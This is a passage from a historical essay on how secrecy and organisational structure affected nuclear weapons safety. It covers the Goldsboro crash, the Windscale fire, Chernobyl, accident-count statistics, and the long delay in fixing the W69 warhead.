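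The laboratories also helped after a Minuteman missile accident in South Dakota in December 1964. During a check, a technician repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This fired a small rocket, which knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor of the silo. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force had asked the laboratories for help but was ready to move the warhead without it. An official from the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear parts advised waiting for people who knew the design. Sandia's engineers were particularly concerned that static electricity from the crane might set something off. Their report recommended that laboratory staff respond to any future accident whether or not the military asked them to.

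Better information would not have solved everything. In the 1950s a Sandia engineer, Del Olson, reported a production problem with a safety switch, and a vice president made clear that a delay was unacceptable, even if that meant a less safe weapon. Olson's group fixed the switch in time. The armed services understood why Sandia wanted a better arming control in bombers but at first declined to pay for it. In 1974 Sandia sent the government a formal warning, known as the Fowler letter, and officials mostly responded by delaying.

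Without the barriers between the two organisations, Sandia would probably have modified the alert bombs sooner and had many more faults to study. It is harder to argue that the barriers caused any particular accident. Their main effect was to prolong a hazard, and no bomb detonated during that time.

Stevens wanted his history to help later engineers avoid the same problems. He intended to circulate it widely in the weapons programme marked "Official Use Only", which restricts distribution but is not a classification level. Reviewers decided it contained too much detail, so he produced a classified version and a shorter one for wider use. He advised readers with access to choose the classified version because it included the outcomes of some contentious events. The Energy Department later classified the shorter version too.

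Some of the deleted passages may contain details that would help a saboteur. But the National Security Archive reasonably questions whether all of them are that sensitive, since Stevens and Sandia originally thought the shorter version needed only a low marking. Much of the section on the Goldsboro crash is missing from the public copy. People with clearances could still request the full history, but a new engineer would have to know it existed and show a need to read it.

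### The Windscale fire

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its own weapons. The reactors used graphite to slow neutrons and air to carry away heat.

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. If they slip back into place, the graphite releases the energy as heat, sometimes suddenly. The physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted the damage during the war, and American engineers gained experience with irradiated graphite from their large plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and on reactors in Canada but had little part in the work at Hanford. They knew neutrons damaged graphite but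 did not fully appreciate how much energy it could store at the fairly low temperatures inside an air-cooled reactor.

In 1952 the graphite in a Windscale reactor heated up unexpectedly while the reactor was shut down. The operators then began warming the graphite from time to time, in a controlled way, to release its stored energy. They started another release on 7 October 1957. The next day the heating seemed from their instrument readings to be dying away too early, so they used the nuclear reaction to add more heat. But the temperature sensors had been placed for normal operation and missed the hottest parts. By 10 October uranium fuel was on fire. Workers put the fire out the following day with water and by cutting off the air, but it had already released radioactive iodine and other material.

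Sir William Penney, the head of the British bomb programme, led an inquiry and finished his report on 26 October. He thought the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. He also found that they lacked suitable instruments and detailed instructions for the procedure.

American secrecy probably made the reactors more dangerous, because better information about graphite might have led British engineers to choose a different design or at least install more suitable sensors. But it does little to explain the mistakes of October 1957. By then, the British had known about the problem with graphite for five years, and a limited agreement in 1948 had restored some exchange with the United States. American secrecy also didn't prevent British managers from writing a proper manual. In *Windscale 1957* (1992), Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the British programme, traced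 the accident to a hurried and overstretched organisation as well as to its scientific isolation.

Secrecy played a clearer part after the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade the Americans to resume nuclear cooperation. He wrote in his diary that Penney's report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it might endanger Congress's agreement. The government withheld the full report until 1988 and published a shorter account that put much of the blame on the staff's errors of judgement. Congress amended the law in 1958, and the two countries resumed exchanging weapon information.

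Senior British nuclear officials had the full report and could act on it, and they never restarted either reactor. Withholding it mainly kept the details from engineers elsewhere and the public. It also hurt the operators, because people who read only the published account learned more about the operators' mistakes than about the poor instruments they had to use.

### Soviet reactors and Chernobyl

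The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was part of a civilian power station, so the accident is only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons. But the ministry that managed the design of this type of reactor, the RBMK, had also built the Soviet bomb and had the same secretive habits as the bomb program. Until 1984, a committee that supervised nuclear power safety was a division of the same ministry.

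The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the conclusions its safety advisers had reached in 1986 and reprinted two later Soviet inquiries. The inquiries identified two serious faults in the reactor. The first was that the chain reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. Measurements from 1973 onwards showed that this effect became much stronger as the fuel aged. Losing all the water could add four to five times the reactivity needed for a runaway too fast to control. The design documents, however, described the effect as slowing the reaction.

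The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow or stop the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the reactor. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could raise the power before reducing it.

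There had been warnings about both faults. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 suggested that a local rise in the reaction could damage an RBMK reactor. The IAEA advisers concluded that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened in that accident, or why, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange information properly. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the control-rod fault. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it, promised changes to the design and said there would be limits on pulling the rods all the way out. He did not make the changes, the limits never came into force, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

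The Chernobyl operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor. They thought the rule was for keeping the power evenly distributed, and did not know that breaking it could make the reactor far more unstable. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes. Feynman had warned the Army at Oak Ridge that people are less likely to follow a safety rule if nobody has told them what it is for.

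During a test on 26 April 1986, the operators shut the reactor down after withdrawing almost all of its control rods. The advisers were not certain what started the final power surge, but they thought reinserting the rods had probably been decisive. They still criticised the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot while the reactor was in an abnormal state.

Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators when they presented the accident to an international meeting in Vienna that August. By early June, reports to the Soviet government's commission had identified some of the design faults, but the experts left these faults out of their papers. Western analysts worked out the effect of the rods from other evidence, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. The advisers later found that some of the operators' alleged violations had not been violations. For example, there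 had been no ban on running the reactor for long periods at low power.

The omissions in Vienna look deliberate, but the failures before the accident are harder to classify. The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication and a weak safety culture, and did not identify a specific secrecy rule that kept the operators ignorant. The warning about the rods reached the other plants, but people there took too little notice of it. The Soviet nuclear industry also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, even though those lessons were public.

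Removing a rule against sharing accident reports might therefore have changed little by itself. The advisers thought a competent independent review would have found the design faults, but the reviewers would have needed both access to the information and the authority to shut down the reactors. Secrecy made such a review less likely because scientists outside the nuclear establishment could not easily examine the design, and the ministry did not have to answer to them.

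### Why organisations learn poorly from accidents

Sociologists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, failures combine in ways nobody expected. Tight coupling means that each failure quickly leads to others, leaving people little time to intervene.

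Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that did dangerous work but had very few serious accidents. They concluded that an organisation can be very safe if its leaders make safety a priority, it has backups for people and equipment, its staff train constantly and have the authority to act, and it learns from its mistakes. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

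In *Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using formerly classified records of American nuclear forces. He found many close calls behind what had seemed an excellent record, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. One of his examples was the bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. It had been patrolling there partly so that, if contact with the base was lost, its crew could check whether the early-warning radar was still standing. If the bomber had crashed into the base instead, it could have knocked out the radar and the backup at the same time, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

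In a conference paper, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan summarised his argument that extra safety devices can create hidden ways for several things to fail together, and that people's narrow interests limit how much an organisation learns from accidents and near misses. His book gives several reasons for this poor learning. The causes of an accident are often unclear, so each group can choose an explanation that suits it. People who fear blame may file inaccurate reports or none at all. Secrecy within and between organisations also keeps accurate reports from those who could use them.

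Sandia's engineers called their new safety switches "goofproofers" because they protected against mistakes by the people handling the weapons. Stevens had heard that the Air Force bluntly told a Sandia manager that it had no "goof-off" personnel. Officers offended by the name were unlikely to volunteer reports of their crews' mistakes, and they could cite the need-to-know principle to justify withholding them.

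The United States has built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear detonation. This is serious evidence for high-reliability theory, although luck may have played a part. But the theory also gives a reason to oppose the kind of secrecy described here, because an organisation cannot learn from mistakes it does not hear about, and a second group of engineers is a poor backup if nobody tells them how the weapons are being used.

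Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, showed that organisations can keep their own members from seeing dangers without classifying anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite years of evidence that the rubber seals in its booster rockets could fail. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's structure, procedures and division of labour prevent people from understanding what is happening. Specialists knew about damage to the seals, but each level of management received a shorter summary than the one below. People also came to treat the damage as normal because the shuttle kept returning safely.

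Sandia had this problem too. When Stevens took charge of coordinating the new safety switches in 1959, he found that the laboratory's project groups had no common approach to placing the switches in a warhead's circuits. Some even used different approaches for different missiles carrying the same kind of warhead. These engineers worked for the same laboratory and held similar clearances, so abolishing classification would not have made them compare their designs.

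Vaughan's work helps in judging how much a secrecy rule matters. If an official stops someone from sharing a warning, as happened to Feynman, removing the rule is likely to help. If people receive the warning but ignore it, as they did with the control rods, the organisation also needs someone with the authority to insist on a response. The ground alert falls between these cases, because the need-to-know principle discouraged the Air Force from telling Sandia, and Sandia had no regular way of finding out.

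It may help to organize compartments by objective rather than by agency. The essay *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* recommends this, arguing that American agencies planned nuclear war badly because each kept its information from the others. The essay is about war plans rather than accidents, but the same idea would work for weapon safety. A compartment for everyone responsible for the safety of a loaded bomber would have included Sandia's designers as well as the Air Force's planners and ground crews.

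Sharing information more widely among insiders carries a risk. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions, which helped them solve problems but also gave Klaus Fuchs more to pass on to the Soviet Union. Telling Sandia about the ground alert would have been much less risky, because its engineers already knew how the bombs worked and many airmen could see that the bombs were on the aircraft.

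## What a partly secret accident record says about the risk

Accident reports help engineers find faults, but people outside the weapons programme mostly want to know how likely an accidental nuclear explosion is. The public record contains two very different totals. The Pentagon lists 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, while a 1970 Sandia study counted at least 1,200 weapons in significant incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Because the first total counts accidents and the second counts weapons, the difference between them does not show that the danger was nearly forty times greater than the government admitted. Neither total is much help in estimating the chance of a detonation.

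### What each total counts

The Pentagon counted each accident as one event, however many weapons were involved. Government researchers compiled its list in December 1980 and January 1981 by searching official records and applying the definition of an accident then in force. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with critical comments. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, burning parts of five nuclear weapons. In March 1956 a B-47 disappeared over the Mediterranean with two capsules of nuclear material and no bomb. Each appears on the list as one accident, but counting weapons, as Sandia did, would give five for the first and zero for the second.

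Sandia also included less serious events. The Pentagon counted the warhead's fall in the South Dakota silo in 1964 as an accident. When another warhead fell about eight feet aboard a Navy ship in 1966 and was only dented, the researchers called it a "significant incident" and left it off, although an earlier Pentagon list had included it. Such choices change the total a great deal. *Newsweek* reported that officials told President Kennedy about more than 60 accidents since the Second World War, but the Pentagon's later list has only 20 from before he took office.

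The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967) gives a better idea of what the Pentagon's short list leaves out. This secret file covers July 1957 to March 1967, and Sandia's leading safety engineers had never seen it until Schlosser obtained it. Many entries concern inert training weapons or minor damage, but others are more worrying, including two that are not on the Pentagon's list. In one, a live Mark 17 hydrogen bomb fell through the closed doors of an aircraft that was about to take off, and investigators found defects in the wiring insulation and a safety switch. In the other, a crew member who had been on a 22-hour mission meant to open the bomb-bay doors and released the bomb instead.

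Counting the entries in this file doesn't give a reliable number of accidents either, because one entry covers three separate crashes in which aircraft burned with live weapons aboard. The released copy also has deletions made under the Atomic Energy Act, and several entries have a deletion where the type of bomb should be. Readers often cannot tell from those entries whether the bomb had its nuclear material inside, and so whether it could have produced a nuclear explosion.

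### Schlosser's objections to the official list

Schlosser thinks the Pentagon's list of accidents is too short and includes the wrong events. He told Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was incomplete or contained no nuclear material. Some much more dangerous events are missing from the list.

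Schlosser's main example is a fire at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, in January 1961. When the pilot of an F-100D fighter started the engine, the plane dropped its fuel tanks onto the runway, and they ruptured and caught fire. Flames engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the plane, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate. Schlosser believes the fire is missing from the record because it happened overseas, where accidents were easier to conceal, and says the American and British governments both denied it.

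That may be only part of the explanation, since the list includes several accidents at overseas bases. One of them, at a Pacific base in January 1959, was very similar to the Lakenheath fire. An F-100 dropped its fuel tanks during a practice alert and caught fire with a nuclear weapon attached. It is hard to see how a consistent definition could include this accident and exclude the one at Lakenheath. The Pentagon's researchers wrote that the list was complete to the best of their knowledge, but conceded that early reporting rules had varied between the services.

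Schlosser also objects to the definition itself. In the spring of 1960, according to a document he obtained, a crew unloaded a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 bomb from a Navy aircraft with its X-unit charged. The X-unit stores the electricity that fires the detonators, so the bomb was nearly ready to explode. An event like this can easily go uncounted under a definition based mainly on visible damage, because nothing burned or leaked and nobody lost the weapon. Schlosser calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary" and thinks there were hundreds, if not thousands, of serious incidents.

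He is right that the total depends heavily on the definition, but a longer list does not necessarily mean a higher risk of detonation.

### What a record without a detonation can prove

If every accident has the same independent chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear detonation, the chance of *n* accidents without a detonation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without a detonation is unlikely. Statisticians often set an upper limit on *p* at the value that would give the observed run a probability of only 5%. This limit, called the 95% upper bound, is approximately 3/*n*.

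The Pentagon lists 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968. None caused a nuclear detonation, so the upper bound on the chance of one is about 9% per accident. Counting each of Sandia's 1,200 weapons as a separate accident would lower the bound to 0.25%. The longer list makes each accident look safer because it includes more accidents without a nuclear detonation.

Multiplying the ceiling on the risk per accident by the number of accidents per year gives a ceiling on the yearly risk. Over about 18 years, the official list averages 1.7 accidents a year, and 1.7 times 9% is about 0.16. Sandia's count averages 66 a year, and 66 times 0.25% is also about 0.16. The results agree because *n* cancels out: over *T* years, the yearly ceiling is (*n*/*T*) × (3/*n*), or 3/*T*. The record therefore shows only that the average rate of detonations was probably below 0.16 a year, or one every six years.

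The actual risk could have been thousands of times lower than this. Weaver mentions an early military study that put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade if the bombs were loaded onto aircraft. Most people would find that risk intolerable, but if the estimate had been correct throughout these years, the chance of no explosion would still have been about two in three.

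The result also depends on the calculation's assumptions. A dent from a fall is a much weaker test of a bomb's safeguards than a fire, so the 0.25% figure, an average over mostly mild events, is a poor guide to the risk from a bomb in a burning aircraft. Some of the 1,200 weapons also shared an accident with others. Removing the accidents that could not have caused a detonation would leave about 15 on the official list up to 1968. That would double the bound per accident but halve the number of accidents per year, so the yearly ceiling would stay the same. Leaving out the years before sealed weapons raises that ceiling to 0.3 a year for the ten years from 1958 to 1968, so the record is even less informative about the most dangerous weapons.

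### What happened to each bomb at Goldsboro

Details of how a weapon behaved in an accident are more useful than another entry on a list of accidents. On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the aircraft as it broke up. The Pentagon's public summary includes the fact that one bomb's parachute opened and the other bomb broke apart, but leaves out how far either went towards arming itself.

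Sandia's engineers had worked this out by February 1961. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) and a fuller set of reports the government released in 2021 describe what happened to each bomb.

| Part of the bomb | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins, which had to come out before arming could begin | Came out as the aircraft broke up | Came out as the aircraft broke up |
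| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer and batteries | Ran as they would in an attack | The timer did not start the high-voltage battery |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed on "safe" | Was on "safe", but the impact turned its indicator to "armed" and damaged its contacts |
| Condition on the ground | Nearly intact | Broken apart |

In his 1969 memo, Parker Jones wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had kept Weapon 1 from detonating. This did not reassure him, because crews had sometimes flown with such switches armed because of short circuits or mistakes. Weaver explains that many of these switches had small motors that ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. In a bomber that was breaking apart, loose wires could supply the same voltage.

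Other specialists find the same evidence from Goldsboro less alarming. The National Security Archive points out that the safety switch on Weapon 1 worked as intended and that Weapon 2 was not close to detonation. Weapon 2 lacked high-voltage power, and its damaged switch could not have passed a signal. But the Archive also considers the switch highly vulnerable, and the switch on Weapon 2 moved, which is good evidence that a crash could disturb it.

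Jones seems to have the better argument. The disagreement is about how often the last switch would fail in a crash like this one, which engineers can investigate by testing switches and collecting fault reports. Suppose an accident defeats all the other safeguards once every 18 years, and the switch fails in one such accident in 20. The expected rate is then one detonation every 360 years, far below the ceiling of one every six. If the switch fails half the time, the rate is one every 36 years. These failure rates are only illustrations, and a calculation based on one crash could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but engineers can at least use it to identify what they should measure and repair.

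Without such details, outsiders both underestimated and overestimated the danger. Readers of the Pentagon's summary had no reason to think that either bomb had begun to arm. The Center for Defense Information, trying to correct this impression in 1981, reported that the bombs had yields of 24 megatons each and quoted a claim that five of six safety devices had failed. The released records give a yield of four megatons, and Jones counted three failures among four devices. Publishing the accurate sequence would have corrected both accounts and, once the military had retired the bomb, given little help to a saboteur.

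### How engineers support a claim of one in a million

After the crashes of the 1960s, the Pentagon tried to define how safe a weapon had to be. Officials had been using figures that were hard to compare, because some described one weapon and others the whole stockpile, and some assumed that an accident had already happened while others included the chance of the accident. Carl Walske resolved this in a letter that Stevens dates to 14 March 1968. He limited the chance of a detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Both limits concern detonations caused by faulty components before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the first command in preparing it for use. They do not cover someone deliberately arming it. Walske also required weapons to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive detonates at a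 single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be less than one in a million.

We would need about three million accidents without a detonation for experience alone to give a 95% upper bound of one in a million per accident. At Sandia's rate of 66 accidents a year, that would take about 45,000 years. With 1.7 accidents a year and one weapon in each, a stockpile that only just met Walske's limit would have about two chances in a million of a detonation each year. The record up to 1968 rules out only rates more than about 100,000 times higher.

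Engineers therefore divide the problem into parts. As Weaver explains, if a weapon has two independent sets of safeguards and each fails in one accident in a thousand, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Testing each set is much easier than demonstrating the combined figure. Engineers also simulate fires and crashes on computers and check the models with physical tests. This method is reasonable, but multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one fire can disable both sets, the true chance could be close to one in a thousand.

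Testing also has limits. According to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, based on a talk by former Sandia director Jill Hruby, the laboratory takes about 13 weapons of each type from the stockpile every year, removes the nuclear explosive package and puts them through tests that include crashes, fires and lightning. It aims to be 90% confident of finding, within two years, any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons. These tests are useful for finding common manufacturing faults and signs of ageing, but they would probably miss a defect in one weapon in a thousand.

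People outside the programme can follow this reasoning but mostly cannot check it. In *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, Elise Rowan explains that a classified document for each type of weapon lists the conditions the weapon might meet. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether engineers have left out an important kind of accident. The Pentagon acknowledged in its safety manual in 2014 that engineers may not have tested combinations of abnormal conditions extensively. Rowan also found it unclear whether the calculations included mistakes by the crews who handle deployed weapons. The laboratories and departments that build and operate the weapons do much of the assessment, although outside experts with access review parts of it.

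A 2012 workshop organised by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists offers some independent reassurance. Participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing American warheads. Their confidence is plausible because modern weapons have much better safeguards than the bombs at Goldsboro. But the public still has to trust the experts' judgement, because the most relevant test results and accident analyses are secret.

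Experts have not always been able to calculate the risk either. In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the stockpile found that engineers could not predict when a weapon would detonate in certain abnormal environments, or even show analytically how unsafe it was. According to a 1987 Sandia history that the National Security Archive obtained, senior officials reasoned that they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually because no accidental detonation had occurred. But 25 years without an accidental detonation rules out only rates higher than about one every eight years.

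## How known faults in American warheads went unrepaired

In the mid-1970s, the officials who thought they could improve the stockpile gradually already knew which weapons worried Sandia's engineers and what the engineers wanted done. One of those weapons, the W69 missile warhead, was still on alert bombers in 1990. Almost all of the argument took place in secret, so it is a good case for testing whether secrecy delays repairs.

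### What fire could do to an older warhead

In the late 1960s Sandia assigned a group led by Stan Spray to find out how weapon parts behave in accidents. The group burned, baked and crushed the parts. It found that fire can char a fibreglass circuit board, normally an insulator, until it conducts electricity. Melted solder, which designers had expected to break a circuit, could flow back and reconnect the wires. Stray current might then reach the detonators by an unplanned route. The engineers said they could no longer predict what an older warhead would do in a fire, though they did not claim that it would probably explode.

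By 1972 Sandia had developed a solution, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which combines a barrier, strong links and a weak link designed to fail first in heat. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, explains how the design meets Carl Walske's limit of one in a million. Each weapon has two strong links. One passes current only after receiving a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other only after sensing motion that matches the weapon's proper flight. Tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that each link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so the pair would meet the limit if the links fail independently.

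This system blocks stray electricity, but it cannot stop a crash from setting off the explosive around the plutonium. Insensitive high explosive makes that much less likely, because it detonates only on impact at 1,200 miles an hour or more, while the conventional kind may detonate at about 100. But it contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it is heavier or less powerful.

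A fire-resistant core is designed to contain molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel, at about 1,000°C. It may fail in burning missile propellant, which is hotter, and it will fail if the explosive around it detonates. It is therefore mainly useful in weapons that also have insensitive explosive. Preventing a detonation matters more than containing the plutonium in a fire. The Drell panel estimated that an explosion could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres with plutonium, and a fire about one.

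The panel described the electrical system as relatively simple and inexpensive. The first bomb to have it, a version of the B61, entered service in 1977, and new weapons generally got it after that. The long dispute was about the thousands of older weapons.

### The Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy, who had added flight-sensing switches to a missile warhead in the 1950s, became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports, and they frightened him. He required new designs to use the new system and asked his superior, vice president Glenn Fowler, to press for changes to weapons already in service.

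They first met resistance from their own colleagues. When they briefed Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, opponents argued that modifying old weapons would imply that the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years and would use up research money. Everyone in the room had a clearance, and nobody was hiding the evidence from them. In April the two men briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, and he took no action.

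That autumn Fowler put the warning in a letter to Graves with the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Sandia Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes a copy. According to the National Security Archive, Fowler argued that seven air-delivered weapon systems had safety problems serious enough that the government should modify or retire them.

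Peurifoy later said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because it had destroyed plausible deniability. The letter was no more public than the briefings had been, but it left a written record of what its recipient had been told and when, which made it harder for him to claim he had misunderstood. This suggests that even a secret warning can put some pressure on its recipient, though in this case it was not enough to get the weapons changed.

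Starting in 1975, Spray and his colleagues showed officials a display board of parts they had burned and crushed. Donald Cotter was one of the first to see it. He was a former Sandia engineer who now chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the civilian weapons agency. Stevens, who led Sandia's safety work and sided with Peurifoy, wrote that Cotter and other officials reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". They saw the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

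By mid-1985 the engineers had briefed about 2,200 people, some 800 of them from outside Sandia, so the information was secret but not closely held.

### Studies instead of repairs

The government responded mainly by commissioning studies. The Pentagon and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had briefly inherited the Commission's weapons work, jointly examined the safety of the whole stockpile. The Pentagon also ran a separate review for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stevens recalls that the Pentagon never gave the results of this review to Sandia or the civilian agency, even though a Sandia engineer, Bill Hoagland, had worked on it full time. This compartmentalisation probably did not do much harm, because the review had left accidental nuclear detonation to the joint study.

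Secret warnings did sometimes get a quicker response. In June 1975 officials at Los Alamos and Livermore wrote to the civilian agency about "POPCORN", the possibility that one weapon's accidental detonation would set off others stored or carried beside it. They had looked at this risk before, but said new calculations showed "there may be a problem". The letter led to a new study, finished in September 1977, of how the armed forces stored weapons. Stevens considered the letter whistle-blowing, since critics could have taken it as an admission that the laboratories had missed something.

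That autumn Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel working for Peurifoy, began a plan for repairing the stockpile. He worked out which weapons the government should retire, modify or replace, and in what order, using only the factory capacity it already planned. The plan reached the Pentagon in September 1978. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the goal in principle, but it preferred to replace old weapons and would consider modifying them only if this did not interfere with producing new ones. It accepted two of the proposed modification programmes, asked for more studies of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17 more. Only three programmes to modify hardware went ahead. Stevens says the safety goals were instead achieved over time by retiring weapons early and changing where and how the military deployed them.

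Waiting for replacements is reasonable if they arrive soon, because there is little sense in rebuilding a bomb that will be scrapped in two years. But new weapons often arrive late, and crews go on handling the old ones in the meantime. Work on the Mark 28 bomb, which was at the top of Brodie's list, began in 1984 and stopped a year later because the money ran out.

The offices that might have insisted on faster progress were also getting weaker. In 1977 Cotter cut the nuclear safety staff of his committee from three officers to one and lowered the rank of the remaining post. An Army safety official, Joe Luger, repeatedly blocked an agreement that would have confirmed the civilian agency's right to an independent judgement about safety. This account comes from Stevens, who disliked Luger intensely, so it may not be entirely fair. Stevens attributed the decline to reorganisations, retirements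 and the loss of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had acted as a watchdog in Congress, and wrote that he saw no sign of a conspiracy to weaken the arrangement.

Congress abolished that committee in 1977. Schlosser told Nextgov that this greatly reduced oversight, and that the government kept the safety problems from Congress for years. His account is broadly right but a little too strong, because in 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" insensitive explosive for all future nuclear weapons. Its members therefore knew at least that a safer explosive existed, though they did not ask for it in the weapons already on the bombers.

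In 1985 a presidential commission under William Clark, a former national security adviser, reviewed the management of the weapons programme. It observed that engineers had identified in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer, and found it "distressing" that the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

### The missile on the alert bombers

The W69 was the warhead of the short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A, which B-52 bombers carried. It had neither the new electrical system nor insensitive explosive. Crews on ground alert practised starting their engines with the missiles loaded. The Drell panel later worried in particular that an engine could catch fire during one of these drills, or that another aircraft using the runway could crash into a loaded bomber. People had been raising concerns about the system since 1974.

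An accident similar to the first of these happened in September 1980, when an armed B-52 caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Eight years later Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl. The Air Force improved its firefighting and changed its engine-start drills in the early 1980s, which probably lowered the chance of a serious fire, but it left the missiles on alert.

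In 1988 the Energy Department asked a panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House official, to review how it managed weapon safety. The panel used the W69 as a case study and concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government dealt with the faults engineers had raised. Moe briefed the military and the Pentagon, but the briefings led to no action.

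The deadlock began to break by chance in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Peurifoy showed him a photograph of the Grand Forks fire, a list of the officials already briefed, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the energy secretary, thought about it, and Peurifoy said Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise the matter. Soon afterward, Moe had to interrupt a holiday to brief the secretary.

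Watkins had not heard about the W69 before, even though he was one of the two cabinet members responsible for nuclear weapons and was entitled to know any secret about them. His department had not passed the warning up to him, which is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to legal secrecy.

The missiles were still on alert a year after Glenn's visit. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's directors testified before Congress, and secrecy eased, especially after *The Washington Post* exposed the issue in 1990. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers while the Air Force studied their safety. By the end of the year, he had permanently banned loading them on alert B-52s in peacetime.

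The Drell panel wrote that the decision followed "public disclosure of the safety concern". The timing doesn't prove that the *Post* caused it, since the testimony and Watkins's interest also added pressure to remove the missiles. But sixteen years of internal warnings had not got them off the bombers, and the order came soon after the public learned of the concern.

### The Drell panel

The House and Senate armed services committees had asked for an independent review, and Drell's panel reported in December 1990. It praised the military's care and professionalism, and pointed out that no American accident had scattered plutonium since the airborne alert ended in 1968. But it found that at the start of 1990 only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical system, and only a quarter had insensitive explosive. Many of the other weapons did not meet the standards that Walske had set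 in 1968.

Some of the danger had been discovered only recently. In the previous three years, faster computers had allowed the laboratories to simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that the older calculations had sometimes been misleading, and that for some warheads an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than experts had believed. Officials in the 1970s did not have these results, but they had known about the electrical safety problems and had ignored them or postponed dealing with them.

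The panel made seven recommendations about how the government dealt with safety concerns, and most of them tried to give a cleared expert's warning more force. Two would have created new bodies:

- "Red teams" of government experts from outside the design team would look for flaws in each weapon and could take an unresolved disagreement up to the secretaries of defense and energy.
- A small advisory committee of experienced civilians and retired officers would report directly to both secretaries.

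The panel also wanted the directors of the weapons laboratories to have direct access to the secretaries on serious safety matters. A one-star admiral chaired the main safety committee, though some of its members had two stars. The panel wanted the job open to civilians because an officer in that position might have to choose between safety and promotion. It also thought that in any dispute, officials should require proof that a weapon is safe rather than accept a lack of evidence that it is unsafe.

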